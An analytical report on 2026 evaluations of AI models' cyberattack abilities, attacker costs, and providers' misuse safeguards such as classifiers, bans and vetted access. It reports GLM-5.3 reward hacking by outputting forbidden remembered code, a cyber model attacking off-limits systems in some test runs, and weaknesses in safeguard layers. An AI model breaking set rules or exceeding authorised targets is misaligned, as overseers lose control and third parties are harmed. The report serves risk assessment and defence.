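In October 2026 Irregular published results for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It gave the released model 13 multistage scenarios based on real incidents that required it to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps, and recover when an approach failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none of the 13. In those three it moved from an initial foothold to internal services, worked across several machines, and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. It had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3's launch.

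Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is a generous standard. In a separate assessment, not identical to GLM-5.3's, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59% across all ten and about two-thirds on the nine it completed. GLM-5.3's success rate on the three scenarios it completed may be high or low, because one success was enough for each to count.

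GLM-5.3 looks much closer to guarded models on single exploits. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Anthropic found that the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. The two sets of tests can't be compared precisely because they involve different guarded models and testers. But the results are consistent with AISI's July tests, where open-weight models were further behind on a long attack than on narrow tasks.

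Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill came from memory. In tests where the model had to find flaws that the testers had added to open-source programs, it could reconstruct the original code from its training and compare the two versions. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by providing an early clue and sometimes only by confirming what the model had already found. The instructions allowed this, but it means the score overstates how well the model finds flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models.

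Irregular then ran another set of tests in which it explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output remembered code. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule that the test depends on. None of this happened in the three completed attack scenarios, so it does not discredit them, but it does suggest that results on well-known public code overstate how well the model would do against a company's private software. An agent that ignores restrictions is also less predictable for its user, including an attacker who needs it to stick to a plan.

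### When an unreliable agent is good enough

How reliable an attacking agent must be depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. An agent that completes one run in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. If failed runs cost little and nobody notices them, the attacker can run the agent again. An attacker who will accept any victim can also try many targets, and may break into a few even with a low success rate on each.

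Repeated attempts help an attacker less when defenders react. If defenders notice half of the failed runs and shut the attacker out for good the first time they notice one, the agent's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 18%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. If they notice every failed run, it falls to 10%. These figures assume that defenders never notice a successful run, which favours the attacker.

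Agents have proved very reliable mostly on undefended networks. The two Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run, but nobody was monitoring it. On Irregular's shorter tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85% respectively. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. In these few tests, the newer model was more reliable at breaking in but hardly any better at evasion, which matters most on a monitored network.

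### Do better scaffolds narrow the gap between models?

A scaffold can take over some of the work that models do badly, such as keeping records or deciding when to stop. People who build scaffolds therefore often argue that a good one can make a weaker model perform as well as a stronger one. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary programming tests.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases where the scaffold (the "harness" of the title) made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Researchers often report differences of two to four points as an advance in models. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a test of general assistants in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points, and another study in which it reversed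 the ranking of models.

Other comparisons find that the scaffold has a much smaller effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) with three scaffolds each on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, while three scaffolds running Opus 4 or 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

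Even a scaffold with a large effect narrows the gap between models only if it helps the weaker one more. There is slight evidence that this sometimes happens. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites scores that vary between scaffolds by up to 11 points for the closed GPT-5 and 15 points for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) suggests why results conflict. When a scaffold performs every critical step itself, scores rise and the models look alike, whereas a slim scaffold exposes the differences between them. A scaffold can therefore hide a model's weaknesses on tasks that the scaffold's builders anticipated, but it helps less when something unexpected happens.

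In the few published security comparisons, purpose-built software does well on narrow tasks. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well models find one class of web flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, ahead of two Claude Code set-ups at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own specialised system scored between 53% and 61%. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS says its system, which turns its experts' methods into fixed workflows, enabled GLM-5.2 to reproduce 93.6% of the known flaws in a public benchmark. But reproducing a known flaw from a description is a bounded task, so this result is little evidence of how the system would perform in a long attack on an unfamiliar network.

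Adjustments made for one model may also fail on the next, so an attacker who has tuned a scaffold may have to redo part of the work with every new model. Shao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a short hint about the services it faced, and the share of runs in which it found the information it needed rose from 65.5% to 95.4%. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint cut that share from 98.9% to 79.1%.

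The evidence here does not show that scaffolds generally remove the difference between open-weight and guarded models, because someone with a guarded model can use the same scaffold, as far as the service's safeguards allow.

### Will the engineering barrier last?

Attackers may need little more than general-purpose agent software, which anyone can download for free. For its own exploit test, described on its *GLM-5.3* page, Z.AI ran the model inside Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programmers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found that elaborate agent software was not reliably better, and that minimal software with a well-designed interface could do nearly as well.

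Newer models do more of the planning that earlier ones lacked. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's multistage scenarios, and GLM-5.3, launched about two months later, completed three. Among guarded models, the average success rate on such scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took five hours and 18 minutes, with no human help. An agent that can work coherently for that long needs much less outside management than the systems whose failures researchers documented at the start of the year.

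Validating results is the barrier most likely to last. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, distinguish suspected flaws from confirmed ones, and both from exploits that work reliably against a hardened target. In their model, the cost per confirmed flaw is the total cost of generating and checking all reports, divided by the number of genuine ones.

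As a hypothetical example, suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $1 each, and a specialist paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each one. If 10% of the reports are genuine, each confirmed flaw costs $510. Only $10 of that is for the model, so making the model free would save less than 2%.

Organisations with security expertise still seem to do much of the work behind GLM-5.3's discoveries. When Z.AI launched the model, it pointed to a public register of software flaws. In *GLM-5.3*, noze counted 2,436 findings there in August 2026, of which one security company had submitted 56%. University laboratories and NSFOCUS had submitted many of the others. noze read the total as the output of a coordinated programme, not of a model alone.

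However, Pesoli and colleagues are mainly concerned with defenders, who have to assess every plausible report and ship a safe repair. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can often find out by trying it. Models can increasingly run such tests themselves. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device, tried its exploit on databases it had created itself, and only then applied it to the target message. Such testing is easiest when the attacker has a copy of the target to practise on and success is obvious. It is harder when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for the over-optimistic checkers that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied, or when a failed test would alert the defenders. In those cases an experienced person can still get much more out of a model than a novice can. Irregular also found that even GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

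## What do computing power and money add to the barrier?

An unreliable agent can still be useful to an attacker who can afford to run it many times. Before the first serious attempt, the attacker must pay for hardware or accounts, a copy of the target to practise on, and the trial and error of getting the agent to work. After that, each further attempt costs little more than the tokens the model reads and writes. The fixed costs can be a hundred times the cost of another attempt, so a low price per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of getting started.

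### Why most users rent

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the AI market, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion class. At 16 bits each, three trillion weights take up six terabytes. Storing them at four bits each reduces that to 1.5 terabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. A good laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a fiftieth of even the compressed size. Some data-centre chips have 192 gigabytes, but it would take eight of them to hold the compressed weights and 32 to hold the uncompressed ones, with hardly any room left for the text the model is working on.

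Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This means they need less calculation but not less memory, because the next token may require different weights. A computer can fetch weights from a disk as needed, but the model then runs very slowly.

A hosting company avoids most of this waste by sharing its machines among many customers, each of whom pays only for their own tokens. Someone who buys or rents a whole machine pays for it even when it is idle, so self-hosting makes financial sense only for heavy use. Most people who use the largest open-weight models therefore pay a hosting company for access, which puts that company between an attacker and the model.

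Smaller models need less hardware. In August 2026 Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 160 gigabytes, which is too much for a gaming computer but not for an expensive workstation. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run this model day and night, and that it needs almost no human help with attacks. The claim about savings is plausible for people in rich countries. The tests described so far don't support the claim about human help, because Irregular tested the full GLM-5.3 rather than Flash, and the full model completed only three of 13 long scenarios.

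### The patch gap

The best evidence on fixed and repeat costs comes from attacks on web browsers. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a repair to a security flaw appears in the published source code before the next version reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Mozilla labels such repairs as ordinary improvements, but someone who studies the changed code may be able to work out the flaw while everyone still using the old version is exposed to it.

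In the past, few attackers could turn a software fix into an attack. Anthropic writes that doing so had long depended on scarce expertise in reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works from the finished product. Its restricted model, Mythos Preview, built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, so keeping code private doesn't prevent such attacks.

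In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do such work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving GLM-5.3 a Firefox release and only the information that was public when it came out. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on or downloading anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model had a few simple tools and one opening instruction, and then worked without help, deciding which code changes concerned security and which flaws to use.

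GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours. On the most recent releases, Firefox's other protections still kept the model away from the visitor's files after it exploited the flaw that the unshipped fix addressed. The model got past those protections with a second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that it found this flaw again in every attempt.

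Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but they have not shown whether one would work on the new version.

### What Epoch AI paid for

Once everything was in place, attacking a Firefox release cost Epoch AI about $1,000 in API charges. Its total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000, including the cost of building a realistic offline test environment and running preliminary tests. That averages nearly $17,000 for each of the six releases, but a seventh would have added only about $1,000 if the method still worked.

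Ament and colleagues say they wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. That description fits the $1,000 figure better than the $100,000 one. An attacker could skip some of the research costs, such as recreating what was public on several past dates, but would probably also spend money on approaches that fail. A first attacker starting from nothing would therefore likely spend an amount somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

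Attackers may also have to pay a fixed cost more than once. The attacks on the latest Firefox releases all relied on the same unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Anyone who had spent heavily on a method that used this flaw would now need to find a replacement, at an unknown price. Defenders can cost an attacker more money by fixing a flaw that many attacks share than by fixing flaws that are each used in only one attack.

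Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might have worked. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, as a candidate. But the result does show that an attacker can pay the fixed cost and get nothing, even though a similar sum produced a repeatable attack on the other browser. An attacker has to be able to afford to lose the whole amount, which rules out many people who could easily find $1,000.

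Finding a flaw can be much cheaper than building an attack on it. The security company Xint asked seven generally available models to find a critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September, when one model needed only 13 minutes. An earlier model had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. The test covered a single flaw that the testers already knew about, and Xint has a commercial interest in the result because it sells automated testing. Still, the $4 search contrasts sharply with Epoch AI's experience, in which $100,000 was not enough to turn public fixes into a working attack on Chrome.

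Knowing where to look also saves an attacker money. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about and whose agents found it before the public patch. Attackers are also interested in fixes. KIberblick mentions an open-source maintainer whose security fix drew a scan within ten minutes. In *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports that Google discovered an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits.

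How much $1,000 buys depends on how long the gap stays open. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit may have only a few days to use it. A slow computer would leave even less time. If a home machine ran GLM-5.3 at a tenth of the speed of Epoch AI's hosts, 12 hours of work would take five days and 48 hours would take 20. Updates for routers and phones often take weeks or months to reach users, and KIberblick reports that Epoch AI worried most about these cases. For such devices, the same $1,000 could buy much longer use of an exploit, and slow hardware would matter less.

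### A cheap run is not a cheap success

The cost of a further attempt varies widely between models. In July 2026 AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models with other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. The GLM-5.2 figure is consistent with Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which put the model's running cost at about half that of leading US models.

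The cost of running an agent also depends on how the host charges for text the model has already processed. Pesoli and colleagues give Opus 4.6's list price as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so 100 million tokens should cost at least $500. AISI's figure of $85 is lower, presumably because providers discount repeated text. An agent sends much of its earlier work back to the model at every step, so these discounts are especially important for long attacks.

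An attacker cares about the average cost per success. If a run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, this is c/p, assuming that failed runs cost as much as successful ones. For example, an $85 run that works half the time costs $170 per success, while a $1.19 run that works once in 200 attempts costs $238. To match Opus on this measure, V4-Pro would have to succeed only 1.4% as often, and GLM-5.2 would have to succeed 54% as often.

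The formula doesn't apply when the chance of success is zero. An attacker could buy 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but all 71 will fail if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires. Kimi K3 seems to have lacked such a skill in CAISI's July exploit tests.

For a fairer price comparison, AISI looked only at tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The cheaper model is just as reliable on these tasks, so its lower price is a real saving. But the comparison leaves out tasks that the cheaper model can't do, and an attack may depend on one of them.

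The same caution applies to AISI's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Martin reports that each successful attack on the simulated networks cost about $42. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* describes this as the average API cost of successful runs, which appears to leave out the cost of failed ones. Seven of ten attempts failed on Doing Life, and nine of ten failed on Doing Life Advanced.

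If failed runs also cost $42, the average cost per success was $140 on the Doing Life network and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. Failed runs may well cost more, because an agent that never reaches its goal can keep going until it hits the limit, which Faisal gives as 200 million tokens. If they cost twice as much, the averages rise to about $240 and $800. The small number of attempts adds more uncertainty. Even if every run cost $42, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate corresponds to a cost per success of about $65 to $600 on Doing Life and about $95 to more than $16,000 on Doing Life Advanced, where only one run succeeded.

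None of these estimates includes the cost of writing a scaffold or of gaining initial access to the company, which AISI gave the model on Doing Life. They also don't apply to Zero Energy, which the model never completed. But on a poorly defended network that resembles Doing Life, a few hundred dollars would probably cover the model's part of an attack, so the price of tokens is unlikely to stop anyone.

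### Hosting companies as a point of control

As long as the largest models are too big for most people's computers, hosts can notice attacks. Each Firefox attack took the model at least 12 hours, and all the code it read and the exploits it wrote passed through a host's machines. Even a host that ignored single requests might have noticed the pattern over that time.

Ament and colleagues triggered no refusals or safeguards from any provider, including Z.AI itself. They presented the work as a security exercise but say it was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. AISI also encountered no refusals when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro.

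The hosts may not have looked for this kind of misuse, or their checks may have missed it. They may also have noticed the work and correctly judged it to be legitimate research. Defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw matters, so a host that stopped all such work would lose honest customers. Epoch AI's experience is therefore good evidence that hosts' checks did not stop one long and expensive attack project in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence of what hosts would do if they had reason to suspect a particular customer.

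There is little other public evidence about hosts' checks. Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, says in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the model itself adds little protection because Z.AI released it without meaningful safeguards. Some hosts also promise to keep no data. *how far behind are open models* notes that researchers with private test questions use such hosts so that the questions do not leak. These hosts can check requests as they arrive but cannot investigate them later.

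*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, before other companies could host it.

Criminals might also become hosts. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects a "dark economy" of people who sell access to open-weight models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. The seller would pay for the hardware and spread the cost among customers, who would get cheap access from a host that didn't want to stop them. This was a prediction, and such a seller would still have to obtain many expensive chips. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Data Governance Signal lists a November report in which Google described attackers using stolen credentials for AI services. The victim then pays for the tokens, so their price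 is no barrier to the attacker.

### Whom the costs still hold back

Governments and large criminal groups can afford everything described here, including a failure like the one with Chrome. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that in 2024 offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $5–7 million for one that worked on iPhones. Those prices are for secret, reliable exploits of flaws that have no fix, so they aren't directly comparable with an attack that works only until the next update. But an organisation that can pay them is unlikely to be deterred by $100,000 in API charges.

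For a skilled individual or a small gang, the initial spending is a serious obstacle, especially when it may produce nothing. They can still afford many attempts against weak networks, or against flaws that others have already described. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a single operator with a cheap open-weight model compromised 395 organisations by using two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The initial spending also stops being an obstacle if somebody who has paid for the trial and error shares or sells a working tool.

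A novice can easily buy tokens but may not know how to use them well. Epoch AI spent much of its money finding out what worked, and someone who can't tell a promising failure from a hopeless one could spend the same amount and learn very little. For novices, money and engineering skill amount to one barrier, which will fall as agents need less supervision.

Many attackers can get in without paying for a new exploit, so the high cost of a browser attack doesn't stop them. Pesoli and colleagues point out that stolen passwords and already known flaws are often cheaper. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by abusing credentials in 22% of breaches, exploiting a vulnerability in 20% and phishing in 16%.

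Hardware mainly holds back people who want to run the strongest open-weight models without any host seeing their requests. It is uncertain how long this will last. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. That October it estimated that open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the frontier, so having to fit on a home computer seems to have lengthened the delay by at most nine months.

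If the one-year figure still held and applied to cyberattacks, home computers could run models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It could easily take longer, because the figure is more than a year old and comes from general benchmarks, which may not reliably predict whether a small model can finish a long attack.

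## How do commercial providers detect and stop misuse?

Epoch AI's Firefox attacks ran for many hours on hosting companies' machines without a refusal. Companies that sell guarded models use several layers of safeguards against such work, and can switch a model off if the safeguards seem inadequate.

Anthropic and OpenAI both call this layered approach defence in depth. If one layer misses 10% of harmful requests and a second independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. But if both layers miss the same requests, the second adds nothing. OpenAI concedes that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely harming defensive uses.

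### Refusals and classifiers

Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so they still work when a provider removes the outer controls for a trusted customer. But the model's only input is the conversation, so it can't check whether someone who asks it to test a company's network works for that company. The developer also has to retrain the model to change what it refuses.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complete requests for advanced and potentially dangerous work, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of these requests with all its safeguards on and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards off. Trained refusals therefore stopped about 98% of the requests on their own, and the system-level safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the rest. OpenAI designed the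 test itself and included only high-risk requests, which should be the easiest to recognise. System-level safeguards may contribute more when a request is ambiguous.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company also trained the model to decline a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An account's past behaviour can therefore change how the model answers its next request.

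A company can improve its classifiers without retraining the main model. When one of Fable 5's classifiers detects potentially harmful cyber work, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, according to how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. "Dual use" work, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), is useful to both.

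| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, surveying public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
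| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

The high-risk category is the hardest to handle because a criminal and a penetration tester may send the same request, and a classifier usually can't check the context that distinguishes them. Anthropic therefore intends to block all high-risk work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

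Anthropic's boundary between high and low risk depends on what other companies' models can do, which is an application of marginal risk. When an open-weight model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, finding that kind of flaw counts as less risky under Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a small classifier error is more likely to block harmless work than to allow an attack. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

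When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifiers had stopped the model from making any progress on its tests of offensive cyber ability. Nobody tried to get around the safeguards in those tests, so the results show how the classifiers handle open requests, not jailbreaks. In ordinary use, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that also includes interventions over biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

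Even if the classifiers flag fewer than 5% of sessions, they can raise many false alarms. Suppose they flag 5% of sessions, one session in 10,000 is malicious, and they catch 99% of those. Out of a million sessions, they would flag 50,000, of which 99 would be malicious, or about one in 500. The true rate of misuse is unknown, but if it is anywhere near this low, a provider can't ban customers for a single flag. Passing the flagged request to a weaker model harms an innocent customer much less than a ban would.

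### From a suspicious account to a ban

Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic for its strongest models, which can help it find attacks that a classifier misses when it checks one exchange at a time. At launch, the company promised not to train new models on this data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. An investigator who starts after that may have only part of the record.

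Automated systems pick out some suspicious accounts, and threat-intelligence staff find others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic combines its own data with information about attackers from outside sources. Investigators can then judge whether a customer who writes malicious code is a student, a security researcher or a known criminal, which the code alone may not reveal. They can't read everything, so automated systems choose most of what they review.

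A ban ends an account's access, but its user can try to open another account or switch to an open-weight model. Bans also tend to come after the misuse has occurred. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware before Anthropic banned them.

Much of this happened before Anthropic introduced its strictest controls. The study covers March 2025 to March 2026, and Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no classifiers that block cyber requests. The bans are therefore weak evidence of how many attackers would get useful help from Fable 5.

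Even after an attack has begun, a provider may see a target's name or stolen data in the attacker's requests and be able to warn the victim before the victim notices anything. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic regularly shares technical evidence and findings with partners in government and industry, but they give no figures for warnings to victims, so outsiders can't judge how often a warning arrives in time to limit the damage. In June 2026 Anthropic also committed to telling the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to sending it threat reports before publication. If a provider warns its competitors too, a banned customer may find it harder to switch to another guarded service, though this makes no difference to someone who runs a model on their own hardware.

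### What Anthropic's banned accounts reveal

Guru and colleagues classified the activity of the 832 accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques, and the median account had used Claude for 16 of them.

Most of these customers wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds developed malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network. The others may have done this by hand or with conventional tools, or may never have reached that stage. Four in five customers in the whole group misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but they were no more dangerous on average than those who used only the chat interface or the API.

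Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could have done. Risk formulas often multiply such components, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Anthropic added them instead so that it would notice an account that had built working malware even if no victim had yet appeared. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry Anthropic, not whether an attack will succeed.

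The average risk score was 46.8. Accounts that used Claude to move through a network averaged 56.4, although part of this difference may arise because the scoring gives extra weight to the most harmful techniques. Technical skill was a poor guide to risk, accounting for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28). The number of techniques an account used was also a poor guide. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 scored 100 out of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used. The group differed from those accounts mainly in its scaffold, which let the model carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

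The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that they are doing riskier things with it.

The evidence that use has become riskier is stronger than the evidence that the number of misusers has grown. A share can rise even if the total number of misusers falls, and the 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned. The company chose accounts whose activities it knew in enough detail to classify, which probably favours those that were active for longer or were fully investigated. This selection could exaggerate how dangerous a typical banned account is.

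Better detection may explain part of the increase in risk too, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The scores draw partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so an improved classifier could find more serious activity even if accounts behaved no differently than before. However, attempts to build tools also became less common in the second half, while attempts to explore networks the attacker had already entered, or take data from them, became more common. That shift supports the claim that at least some attackers had begun to use Claude for later stages of their work.

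None of these figures show what proportion of misuse Anthropic catches. If the amount of misuse stays the same but a company goes from detecting 20% of malicious customers to detecting 40%, its bans will double. If attackers become better at looking legitimate, bans can fall while misuse rises. Companies also decide which cases to publish, and they have reasons both to show that their investigators are effective and to avoid alarming customers. There may be no equivalent figures for open-weight models, because nobody sees what self-hosting users do.

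### Trusted access

Identity checks supply some of the context that classifiers lack. If a company knows that a customer tests networks for a living, it can allow requests that would look suspicious from anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes, but they divide their models into public and restricted versions differently.

Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Fable, with cyber safeguards, and to vetted customers as Mythos, without them. Mythos 5 at first went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and the company has since widened access in steps. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three tiers of its vetting programme include Mythos 5.1. Generally available models, including Fable 5.1, still block most cyber work.

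OpenAI began a trusted access pilot in February 2026 and has since trained separate cyber models for it. Its scheme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red adds models with further cyber training for people who test systems by attacking them. The first such model in the new tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about how often it refused.

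The extra training changed the model's willingness more than its skill. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under standard conditions. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, an easier exploit test, and at finding serious new flaws.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a similar pattern with the version that followed in November. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats the general GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. In both companies' schemes, vetted customers mainly get permission to use abilities the public model already has.

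These designs fail in different ways. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so someone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5's abilities. If the outer layer fails on OpenAI's public models, their trained refusals remain, but those refusals have to hold because these models are highly capable too. GPT-5.6-Cyber has few refusals left, so anyone who took over an approved account could use it for almost anything.

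That makes account security important. OpenAI controls access through identity verification, monitoring and legal declarations, and since September 2026 it has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key. Riley adds that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks by default. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's specialist customers similarly accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters. Such measures make it harder for a thief to use an approved account, but they do less to stop an approved user from misusing it.

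A trustworthy user can also lose control of an agent. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets its user has authorised. It tested this with a difficult assignment surrounded by other systems that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber strayed outside its targets in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. When OpenAI added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations in the test. The test measures whether the model stays within the limits it is given, so it can't show what would happen if a dishonest user authorised an attack on somebody else's system.

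Providers can also give customers a model's results without letting them instruct it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Because customers can't ask it for an exploit, Anthropic can offer the model's defensive abilities to many more people than it could vet. The list could still help an attacker who obtained it, because knowing where a flaw is saves much of the work of exploiting it. Such a product is also useful only for the tasks its designers planned for.

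### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Its identity checks covered a few trusted partners but not the general public.

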